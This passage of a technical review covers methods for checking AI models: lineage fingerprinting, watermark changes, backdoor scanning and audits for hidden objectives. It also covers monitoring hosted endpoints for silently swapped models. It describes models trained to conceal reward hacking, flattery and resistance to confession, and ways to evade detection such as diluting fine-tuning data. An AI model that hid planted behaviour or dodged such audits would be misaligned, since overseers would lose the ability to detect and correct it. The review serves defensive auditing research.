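A checker who can see output probabilities can compare the two models' predictions, but the distance between them does not reliably show whether one model derives from the other. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's probabilities differed more from those of Code Llama, which derives from it, than from those of two independently trained models. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that compares the range of outputs each model's last layer can produce. Its similarity scores were above 0.99 for pruned models but between 0.64 and 0.78 for the three most heavily fine-tuned models.

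Li and colleagues introduced ModelDiff in 2021 for smaller networks such as image classifiers. It gives the original and suspect models the same pairs of inputs and records how far apart each model's two outputs are for each pair. The checker then compares the two models' lists of distances. This works even if the suspect has different output classes, because each distance is between two outputs of the same model.

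A checker who can see only the models' answers can test whether two models agree more often than unrelated models do. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that measures how often the suspect model agrees with its possible parent and with a set of control models. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 55% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 45%. The gap is about 4.5 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

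Similar training data can also produce such a gap. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that this test wrongly linked two versions of Pythia 1.4B that were trained separately on similar data. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of controls, and an owner may not have one trained on the right data.

Sampling settings also make models harder to identify. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *DISTDNA* that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 changed a model's answers about as much as switching to a different model family. Their method allows for this by storing reference answers at several settings, and it picked the right model out of 115 in 81% of cases. But the right model was always among the 115, so the result doesn't show that the method would recognise an unknown derivative.

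These difficulties fit the low black-box scores in the benchmark. Model equality testing did little better than chance on fine-tuned models, which is unsurprising because it looks for differences. TRAP does test for lineage. The owner searches for a strange prompt that makes the original model give a chosen answer, then checks whether the suspect gives the same answer. TRAP did much better when the original was a chat model than a base model without instruction training. For Qwen2.5 14B, the ROC AUC was 0.889 for the chat version and 0.504 for the base version. The search also made TRAP slow. It took nearly 11,000 seconds in a timing test that PDF and REEF each finished in under 50 seconds.

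Much of this weakness doesn't show in accuracy figures. Model equality testing classified about 89% of the pairs correctly, but only about one pair in seven was related, so answering "unrelated" every time would have been correct for about 86% of them.

Newer methods try to close the gap. *Reading Between the Lines* estimates gradients from a model's answers. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues use models' weakness to injected instructions to build fingerprints meant to survive further training and quantisation.

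### Noticing a changed text watermark without the key

A customer without the watermark key can compare answers from before and after a suspected change. Gao and colleagues, who developed model equality testing, included a watermark among their test conditions. They added 2.5 to the logit of every green token, which multiplies its odds against a red token by about 12.

With 250 completions from each version and a false positive rate of 5%, the test's rate of detecting the watermark ranged from 43% for Gemma 2 9B to 100% for Llama 3 8B. It was 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. When the test compared characters instead of tokens, as customers of many APIs would have to, the rates for five models fell to between 23% and 62%. With five times as many completions, the rate for Llama 3 8B rose from 62% back to 100%.

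The test did worst under the stricter rules that Gao and colleagues used to audit live services. These rules allowed both 32-bit and 16-bit weights and set the false positive rate at 1%. On Wikipedia prompts, the test detected the watermark at most 30% of the time for any of four models, and never for Llama 3.1 8B. On coding prompts, which allowed longer answers, the detection rate for that model was 85%.

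The test can miss such a strong watermark, probably because it relies on how often each token appears at each position. The watermark chooses a new set of green tokens after each token, so it may favour a token in one answer and suppress it in another, and much of the effect averages out. An owner with the key avoids this problem by counting green tokens directly.

These experiments added a watermark, and none of the studies discussed here directly measures how well anyone can detect that a watermark has been removed. Model equality testing should detect the removal of this watermark about as often as its addition, because the distance between two sets of answers is the same whichever set comes first. A positive result would not show that the change was to the watermark.

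An owner cannot prove that a watermark was removed without first proving that the suspect model descends from theirs, so the lineage results set a rough ceiling on proof of removal. At a false positive rate of 1%, the black-box methods in Shao and colleagues' benchmark recognised at most 36% of derived models. An owner who can only query the suspect model would therefore be unable to prove removal in about two cases out of three, even with a perfect check for the missing mark. With access to the suspect's weights, the best method recognised 99% of derived models.

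## Looking for a planted change without an intact copy

A company may receive a model from a contractor and have no earlier version to compare it with. Another may have both versions and know that somebody fine-tuned the model, but need to find out what it learned. A hash can't help either company, because both need to know what the weights do.

Every method for detecting a planted change assumes something about the change, the available data or the baseline, meaning an earlier version of the model.

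| Method | Planted change | Data | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger | Has a trigger simple enough for a search to find | Usually some clean inputs | None |
| Classifying models by their weights | Marks the weights much as known backdoors do | Many models labelled clean or altered | None, though a shared ancestor helps |
| Auditing a language model | Shows up in answers or activations that the auditor examines | None | None |
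| Activation differences | Came from training data with a common theme | Ordinary text | The model before fine-tuning |
| Activation spectra | Shifts activations even when no trigger is present | Clean training and test data | A clean earlier version |

### Why reading the weights is not enough

A network has no specification that gives the correct value of each weight. The theorems described earlier show that finding a backdoor in some networks can be infeasible even with every weight available. Most real backdoors are probably not hidden that well, but they are still hard to find.

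*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public effort to detect planted changes. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020. Its evaluators trained 19,264 models and put backdoors, which this field also calls trojans, in about half of them. Research teams submitted detection programs, and the evaluators ran these on models the teams had never seen.

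The programme found that spare capacity helps an attacker. A large network with a simple task has many weights it barely uses, and an attacker can spread a backdoor's effect thinly across them. The programme also found that networks develop similar weaknesses without any attacker. A model trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker could exploit this much like a planted trigger. So a checker who finds a pattern that changes the model's answers may not have found tampering.

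Most scanners also need a model that runs, and having the weights does not guarantee that. In *Achieving Zen*, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues point out that investigators of proprietary systems rarely have the custom code that goes with the weights. Their tool, ZEN, recovers both the code and the weights from a snapshot of the machine's memory, then identifies the public model that the developer started from. It identified this model correctly in all 21 cases tested, and the public model would give a checker at least an approximate baseline. But ZEN relies on the machine's memory being unencrypted, so it would not work on the protected machines that attestation uses.

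### Reconstructing the trigger

This approach, also called trigger inversion, works backwards from the misbehaviour. Neural Cleanse, an early version for image classifiers, follows roughly these steps:

1. Choose a class that might be the attacker's target.
2. Take clean images of other classes and add the same patch to all of them.
3. Use the model's gradients to adjust the patch until the model assigns the images to the target class.
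4. Make the patch as small as possible while it still works.
5. Repeat for every class, and raise an alarm if one class needs an unusually small patch.

Steps 3 and 4 happen together, by minimising

Σ loss(model's answer to x with the patch, target class) + λ · (size of the patch)

where the sum covers the clean images x, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. In an honest model, turning every traffic sign into a speed limit sign might take a patch that covers much of the image. In a backdoored model, a few pixels might be enough.

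The method assumes that the trigger is small and works on images of any class. TrojAI's evaluators deliberately used triggers that broke these assumptions. Some worked on only one class, in one part of the image or in one colour, and others were filters that tinted the whole picture. If a trigger might work on only one class, the checker has to search every pair of classes. For 43 kinds of traffic sign, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43. One TrojAI team reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% by focusing on the classes whose patches were shrinking fastest.

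Scanners can also raise false alarms when two similar classes differ by only a small natural feature. To reduce these, the same team compared each reconstructed trigger with the ordinary differences between the two classes and dismissed triggers that closely matched them. This improved the accuracy of one earlier scanner by 17% to 41%.

Language models are harder to search. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token phrases, and gradients give less direct guidance because a token cannot change by a small amount. The trigger may not even be a phrase, since Reese and colleagues cite a method that plants a backdoor triggered by a topic, such as computer science.

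One TrojAI team instead looked for text that a model had memorised. Their score is high when the first part of a phrase makes the rest far more likely than it would otherwise be, as a trigger does with its planted response. In a 2024 round with 12 test models, the score perfectly separated the altered models from the clean ones. The triggers and responses in that round were fixed strings, so the result is weak evidence that the method would detect triggers based on topics.

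### Classifying models by their weights

A checker can also treat detection as an ordinary classification problem by collecting many models labelled clean or backdoored, summarising the weights of each, and training a classifier to distinguish the two groups. The summaries may include averages, extreme values and singular values for each layer. The trained classifier can classify a new model almost instantly, but it gives only a probability and doesn't identify the trigger.

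A simpler test for image classifiers needs no example models. If a trigger sends any image to one target class, the last layer has to accept a wide range of features as evidence for that class. Its weights for that class therefore tend to have an unusually large sum. Dixon's Q-test measures how far the largest sum stands apart:

Q = (largest sum − second largest) / (largest sum − smallest)

Suppose nine of ten classes have sums between 1.0 and 1.4 and the tenth has a sum of 2.4. Q is then 0.71, and a value at least this high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the sums followed a bell curve. The test assumes that the trigger works on every class and that the inputs to the last layer are never negative, which is true of most common classifiers.

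The table shows the ROC AUC of two weight-based methods in six TrojAI rounds. The first computes summary statistics, and the second applies a linear classifier to selected weights after subtracting those of a reference model. These results are no longer current, since the rounds date from 2022 and 2023.

| Round | Labelled models supplied | Summary statistics | Linear classifier | Best other entry |
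|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 288 | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Game playing, July 2023 | 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Game playing, August 2023 | 222 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

All the detection programs could read the weights, so these rounds do not compare white-box with black-box access. The rounds differed in how many labelled examples they supplied. Few people who check models in practice have 100 or more models of the same kind, half of them with known backdoors. Later rounds supplied fewer, and two rounds on large language models supplied only 11 and 12 examples.

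A change of trigger can make these methods fail. In the second object detection round, the linear classifier did no better than guessing, although another entry reached 0.93. Reese and colleagues suggest that the round's varied triggers left no consistent pattern in the weights.

The results also depend on whether the models started from the same weights. The linear classifier compares weights position by position, which works poorly for models trained from different random starts because their hidden units have no common order. Its developers tried to get around this by sorting each layer's weights by size. On vision transformers trained from scratch for the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, sorting raised the ROC AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. On vision transformers from TrojAI, where most models started from pre-trained ones, sorting discarded useful information and lowered the AUC from 0.98 to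 0.81.

The evaluators generally included only backdoors that worked reliably, which may make detection look easier than it is. They later tested the programs on models whose backdoors worked less often. In the question answering round, the median drop in ROC AUC was less than 0.05. In the 2024 language model round, four teams had scored a perfect 1.0 on the original models, but the worst of the four fell to roughly chance on the weaker backdoors. Only 12 models qualified for that second test, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

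### Audits of models with hidden behaviour

A planted change in a language model may be a bias or a goal with no trigger, and the checker then has to find it without knowing what to look for. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether people could do this. They gave a model the objective of reward hacking (earning high scores in training by unintended means), then trained it to conceal that objective. Three of four auditing teams found it. *AI Deception* (2025) divides such audits into searching the training data, questioning the model and examining its internals.

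Four teams are too few to measure how much access matters. If one team had less access than the others and one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that they were the same team even if access made no difference. The same people also cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit many times. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, by combining two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

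The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each combination of tool and model 16 times. The table shows some of the results, averaged over all 56 models.

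| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Text completion removes the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. For all three, the helper model wrote varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

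White-box access did not always help. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. One reason is that the agent followed false leads. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have.

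The weights may still be useful to an auditor despite these results. None of the five tools compared the model with its original, and a more capable agent might use those tools better. Some of the "black-box" tools also require control over the raw prompt, which many commercial APIs do not allow.

Some behaviours were hard to find without a particular tool. One group of models gave only positive feedback to users who said they were researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and behaved normally with everyone else, much like a model with a triggered backdoor. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this and none of the white-box tools helped. The agent did find it with user sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, combined with a helper model. This worked in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic,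 which gave the agent a trigger to test.

Success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

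Even the higher success rates do not show how well the agent would screen unknown models. The agent was told to identify a planted behaviour, and every model had one, so the benchmark gives no false positive rate. An agent with ten guesses might well report a planted behaviour in an unaltered model.

### What fine-tuning leaves in the activations

A checker who has the model from before fine-tuning can compare the two versions' activations, the numbers that pass between their layers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that the comparison often reveals the topic of the training data, even when the test text has nothing to do with it. The method works as follows:

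1. Run 10,000 random passages through both models.
2. For each of the first five tokens, record the activations in the middle layer.
3. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over the passages.
4. Translate each average into words by finding the tokens that the model associates with it.
5. Add a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, which exaggerates whatever the training taught it.

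One model had learned false facts about baking from invented documents. Its activation differences produced words such as "culinary". When the researchers amplified those differences and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model gave baking instructions.

The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Most had learned false facts, and the others gave harmful advice, expressed fondness for cats or hid a word in a guessing game. An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to describe the purpose of the training, and a second model graded its description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had identified the general topic.

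| Agent's information | Queries allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

White-box access made a large difference here, unlike in *AuditBench*. The tools in *AuditBench* examined a single model, while this method compares two versions and removes everything they have in common. The original doesn't have to be the immediate predecessor. In tests on ten of the models, the agent did about as well when it compared a fine-tuned chat model with the version from before chat training.

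The same paper gives a strong reason not to expect such results from every fine-tune. Each model learned from data with a single theme, so it could improve its predictions by always favouring that theme. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the part of the activations that carried the difference with the original model's values. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the training data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if training had given them an unhelpful bias.

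Mixing ordinary text into the training data also weakened the traces. One ordinary passage for every ten training documents made a substantial difference, and with equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade was never above 2. Broad chat training left little or no trace. An attacker could hide the purpose of a fine-tune by diluting the data, although one of the three models tested then learned the false facts less well.

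Dilution may partly explain the differences between groups in *AuditBench*. The models trained on example conversations were harder to audit, and their training data contained as many generic conversations as demonstrations of the behaviour. The other models were trained on 40,000 documents, all about the fictional model they were trained to play. Those documents also described the behaviour outright, so dilution may not be the main cause.

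None of the 33 models had a backdoor that waits for a trigger. Such a backdoor might have little effect on the activations for random text. The TrojAI evaluators used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, to examine a question answering model whose backdoor was triggered by the word "playfully". They found no feature they could link to the backdoor. A backdoor's effect can be easy to recognise when the trigger is already known. In a separate test on language models, the evaluators trained simple classifiers on activations from inputs with and without a known trigger, and the best classifier for each backdoor had an average ROC AUC of 0.935.

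### Comparing an update with normal updates

Many owners update their models regularly, so the fact that the weights have changed is no cause for alarm. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, propose a method called MIST that checks whether an update changed the activations more than a clean update normally would. The owner first measures what is normal:

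1. Split the original, trusted training data in half. Train a model on one half, then fine-tune it on the other.
2. Run clean test images through both versions and sort them by the class that the model predicts.
3. For each class, make a histogram of the values in the last convolutional layer. This histogram is the "spectrum".
4. Measure the distance between the spectra before and after fine-tuning, which gives one number per class.
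5. Repeat the process to get 15 sets of distances, and calculate their average μ and covariance Σ.

When a real update arrives, the owner calculates its distances x in the same way and combines them into

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

D² is large when the update moved the spectra by an unusual amount or in an unusual combination of classes. If clean distances are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution. With ten classes, only one clean update in 1,000 should then exceed the alarm threshold of 29.6.

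Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on one type of image classifier, ResNet18, with four datasets and eight kinds of backdoor. They compared it with three scanners that examine only the updated model. The rates below are calculated from their published counts, which appear to use the same ten clean models per dataset for every backdoor.

| Method | Backdoored updates detected | Clean updates wrongly flagged |
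|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 58% | 12 of 40 |
| ABS | 53% | 3 of 40 |
| FeatuRE | 64% | 6 of 40 |
| MIST | 89% | 0 of 40 |

MIST did best, but it had an earlier version of the model and examples of clean updates, which the other scanners lacked. The comparison therefore shows the value of a trusted baseline as much as the quality of the method. Forty clean models without a false alarm are also too few to establish a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, since the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

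A further test suggests that the threshold is unreliable. The researchers added a second clean update before the check but kept the original measurements of what was normal. MIST then detected 93% of backdoored models but flagged 6 of the 40 clean ones (15%). The column headings in the published table appear to be in the wrong order, so these figures use the order that matches the stated accuracies. Small samples may make the threshold less reliable, because the traffic sign dataset has 43 classes and 15 examples are too few to estimate how 43 distances vary together without strong assumptions.

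Like a tamper test, MIST detects a departure from the reference. It needs no assumption about what the trigger looks like, but it relies on clean updates resembling the 15 simulated ones. A clean update with a new kind of image or a higher learning rate could raise a false alarm, which the experiments did not test. Pasini and colleagues recommend measuring the normal range again whenever new clean data becomes available. An owner who does so has to be sure that the new data is clean, or a backdoor could become part of the baseline.

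## What monitoring of live services has found

An owner who checks updates with MIST knows when an update arrives and has examples of clean ones. The customer of a hosted model usually has neither advantage, and can only send requests and watch whether the answers change. Since 2024, several groups have tested commercial services this way and found many differences, but outsiders rarely learn what caused them.

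### Hosted Llama models against the published weights

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied model equality testing to 31 endpoints where nine companies hosted four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the models themselves and compare the answers. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as correct. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from both versions in at least half of ten repeated tests.

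Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity failed on all four models, Amazon Bedrock on three, Groq on two, and Fireworks and Replicate on one each. At a false positive rate of 1%, less than one failure would be expected by chance. The count may be low for the larger models, because Gao and colleagues used coding and chat prompts only for the two models with 8 billion weights, and three endpoints failed only on those prompts. The other eight failed on prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia extract.

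Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. This doesn't show that Perplexity had changed the weights, because its answers also varied less than they should have, and a lower temperature or a cut-off on unlikely words would have the same effect.

Only two of the nine companies disclosed an optimisation that could alter the answers. Fireworks said it reused stored answers for similar requests, and Together AI said it quantised models. All of Together's endpoints passed, so either the test missed the quantisation or these endpoints did not use it. The paper discloses that one of the three researchers, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together.

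### Watching endpoints for changes

Comparing an endpoint with published weights only checks it at one point in time. Monitoring an endpoint for months used to be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that ran benchmark questions on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Log probability tracking is cheap enough to run on far more endpoints. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues used it to check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, and flagged 37 changes across 29 endpoints.

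| Provider | Changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
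| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 were on open-weight models, where users might expect the most stability. Most of the endpoints hosted such models, but that explains only part of this. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had three changes in 11.3 years of combined tracking, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or about 1.1. The gap is less certain than it appears, because the changes were not all independent. Two of them appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, and one software update can affect many models at once.

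The alarm rule was also much less sensitive than the method's laboratory results might suggest. Each hour, the monitor compared the latest 24 readings with the 24 before them. It raised an alarm only if the tokens' log probabilities had moved by at least 1 on average, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. A fall from 0.90 to 0.89, the example used earlier, moves a log probability by 0.011. The 37 alarms therefore reflect only large shifts, and the absence of alarms for OpenAI doesn't show that its models stayed the same.

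Comparing one day with the next also misses any change that repeats daily. Chauvin and colleagues raise the possibility that providers use lighter models at peak times. If a provider did this every evening, each day's readings would contain the same mixture of models. Comparing busy hours with quiet ones would reveal the pattern.

Log probability tracking requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that responded in 2025 returned. Border inputs can be used on more services, about three-quarters of the endpoints searched. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days by sending each one up to five border inputs, three times each per day. They counted a change only if the average distance from the reference answers stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then stayed above 0.5 for at least four days.

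Eight endpoints met this condition. One alarm clearly matches a change recorded in Together's public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B, a different model. Two other alarms concerned DeepSeek V3 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had redirected requests for that model to a newer version on 23 January, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that other hosts may have done the same.

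Eight changes in 23 days is a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log probability study. The trial was short, though, and three of the eight changes may have happened because hosts were retiring old models that month. The four-day rule also excludes brief changes, so it would have missed the abliterated copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was online for 53 hours.

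### Why most alarms have no known cause

The two monitoring studies flagged 45 changes, but public records directly confirm only one, the Mistral replacement. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Few of the 37 log probability alarms are likely to be flukes, because ordinary fluctuation would hardly ever produce a jump of 12 standard deviations. The outputs almost certainly changed, but the cause could have been new weights, different chips, a software update or an edited system prompt. In one case, a Chutes endpoint for DeepHermes 3, a model based on Llama 3 8B, began to return different tokens with the same probabilities as before. Chauvin and colleagues think this was a superficial change to the tokenizer,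 the software that converts between text and tokens, so the weights probably stayed the same.

Comparing providers with each other runs into the same difficulty. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* presents IRIS, a test that asks a model for random digits or bits and looks for patterns in the answers, since language models are poor at being random. IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open model. For Qwen3 235B, it perfectly separated a host declaring 16-bit weights from one declaring 8-bit weights. But the two hosts may have differed in many other ways. The 8-bit host gave only one or two distinct answers in 100 attempts, which looks more like the effect of a sampling setting than of rounded weights.

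Documented incidents show that a service can go wrong even when its weights are unchanged. On three occasions in 2025, the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. According to Chauvin and colleagues, two of the incidents were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. A hash of the weights would have matched throughout. Monitoring xAI's API would probably not have helped either, because the modified prompts were in the version on X.

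In the same year, faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. These faults were also outside the weights, and included routing errors that sent requests to misconfigured servers.

Border-input tracking with the rule used in the 23-day trial would almost certainly have missed this. Suppose a border input normally splits evenly between two tokens, and the faulty servers always choose the first. If 16% of requests go to those servers, the first token's share rises from 50% to 58%. The true distance from the reference is then 0.08, far below the alarm threshold of 0.5.

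### Honest settings that set off alarms

Providers choose the sampling temperature, decide whether to exclude unlikely words, add default system prompts and penalise repetition, usually without telling anyone. These choices can greatly alter the text. For example, a presence penalty of 1.5 subtracts 1.5 from the logit of each token the model has already used, which divides its odds by about 4.5.

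Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, measured how often such settings mislead a test. They served five models, each with six combinations of role prompt, temperature and retrieved documents, such as a customer support assistant at a temperature of 0.3. This gave 30 trials with the right model and 60 with a substitute. They tried their own test, KBF, along with IRIS, model equality testing, LLMmap (which identifies a model from its answers to fixed questions) and ZeroPrint (which measures how answers change when the prompt changes slightly).

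| Test | False alarms in 30 trials | Replacements detected in 60 trials |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
| Model equality testing | 29 | 60 |

The comparison is rather unfair to model equality testing, which looks almost useless here. The method assumes the same settings on both sides, so a new role prompt makes its null hypothesis false, and the alarm is correct by the test's definition. Miao and colleagues make a similar point about their multiple-choice test, which cannot determine whether a difference comes from another model, added tools, retrieved documents or some other part of the service.

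*API-TAIL* deals with this by setting the threshold described earlier high enough to allow for every configuration on a list of acceptable ones. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the resulting rule allowed up to 7 unusual answers in 200.

The researchers tried the test on 26 live endpoints that appeared to be honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and 9 for Gemma-4-31B. The false positive rate was below 1% for most endpoints, and the highest was 6.9%. At that rate, a daily audit would produce about 25 false alarms a year on that endpoint, so the test suits occasional audits better than constant monitoring.

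The range of configurations has to include the settings providers actually use. When the researchers removed the five configurations with repetition or presence penalties, the false positive rate for audits of the Qwen developer's own endpoint, which is very unlikely to be serving the wrong model, rose from 3.5% to 26.9%. An earlier study by the same team had found that this endpoint applies a presence penalty of about 1.5.

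The label "honest" is partly an assumption here too, because nobody inspected the weights. The researchers classified endpoints from their documentation, their declared precision and a short check of whether they obeyed the requested temperature. They also set aside ten endpoints that declared 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the temperature. One of these, which documented its own system prompt, failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Of the six Gemma endpoints set aside, five each failed between 13% and 53% of audits with long answers. Whether these failures are false alarms depends on which configurations the customer will accept.

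### Detecting complete replacement through obscure facts

KBF avoids most of the effects of sampling settings by asking about facts. Every large model knows common facts, and its answers about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. In between are questions to which a model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models answer differently. Fang and colleagues use them as follows:

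1. Ask the official model to propose obscure facts with numerical answers, and keep the questions that it answers consistently under different settings.
2. Ask those questions again and count how often the answers differ from the recorded ones. From this, calculate a cautious upper limit p₀ on the official model's mismatch rate.
3. Ask the suspect service the same questions. Raise an alarm if a mismatch rate of p₀ would produce as many mismatches less than 5% of the time.

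For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the official model gave a different answer to 1.3% of 224 questions. That puts p₀ at about 4.4%, so at least 16 mismatches, or 7%, would be needed to raise an alarm. A different model normally produces far more. Among four models that Fang and colleagues compared in detail, one model's answers failed to match another's on 21% to 56% of questions.

A test of KBF on 16 commercial models considered only replacements by a model in the same or a lower price class, since a provider has little reason to substitute a more expensive one. KBF detected all 155 replacements and raised no false alarms in 16 trials with the correct model. With so few trials, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 17%. A later run on a larger set of models added 28 trials, also without a false alarm, which lowers that limit to about 7%.

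The same design makes KBF a poor test for light modifications. Fang and colleagues wanted answers that stay the same under honest variation, and many small changes to the weights would not change those answers either. If a small fine-tune changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to 2% of the questions, the mismatch rate would rise to a little over 3%, well short of the 7% needed for an alarm. The abliterated DeepSeek copy kept its benchmark scores, so it would probably have passed.

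Model equality testing also detects the replacement of a model more reliably than subtler changes, even though it reacts to almost any difference in output. In laboratory tests that compared characters instead of tokens, Gao and colleagues detected every replacement by an unrelated model, but only about 75% of swaps between some closely related Llama models. Watermarks and quantisation were even harder to detect. Replacing a model changes all its weights, and with them the knowledge and behaviour that quantisation is designed to preserve.

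Fang and colleagues also audited relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. KBF flagged seven of the 28 endpoints they tested on six anonymous platforms. Six advertised Claude models and one GLM-4.7. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash passed wherever they were available. Two of the Claude alarms were close to the threshold.

The size of the mismatch gives some indication of what happened. On one platform, 48% of answers for Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to match, about the rate expected from a different model. On another, the rates were 20% and 13%. These lower rates would fit a relay that replaced the model for only some requests, but an unusual configuration might also explain them. Fang and colleagues do not claim to know the cause in any of the seven cases.

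Seven platforms sold the same Claude models at both a low and a higher price. KBF flagged the cheap version of Opus on five of them and the more expensive version on one. For Sonnet, it flagged the cheap version on two and the more expensive version on one. This pattern fits an incentive to cut costs. Other researchers have found more frequent problems in this market. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of endpoints failed a fingerprint check.

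### When only some requests reach a different model

Partial replacement is harder to detect than complete replacement. If one request in ten goes to another model, any average over the answers moves only a tenth as far as it would if every request did. By the inverse-square rule given earlier, a test based on averages then needs about 100 times as many answers.

Detection is cheaper if the other model sometimes gives an answer that the approved model almost never would. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* calls such an answer a "tell". Let ε be the share of requests that go to the other model, and q the chance that one of its answers is a tell. Each query then produces a tell with a probability of at least εq, and the chance that m independent queries produce none is at most

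(1 − εq)^m ≤ e^(−εqm)

If the checker accepts a probability δ of missing the replacement, the number of queries needed is

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

In the paper's example, a 4-bit copy of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights replaces the 16-bit original. When asked for 16 random bits, the copy gave an answer that revealed the substitution 42% of the time. If the copy answers 10% of requests, detecting it with 95% confidence takes ln(1/0.05) / (0.1 × 0.42) queries, which rounds up to 72.

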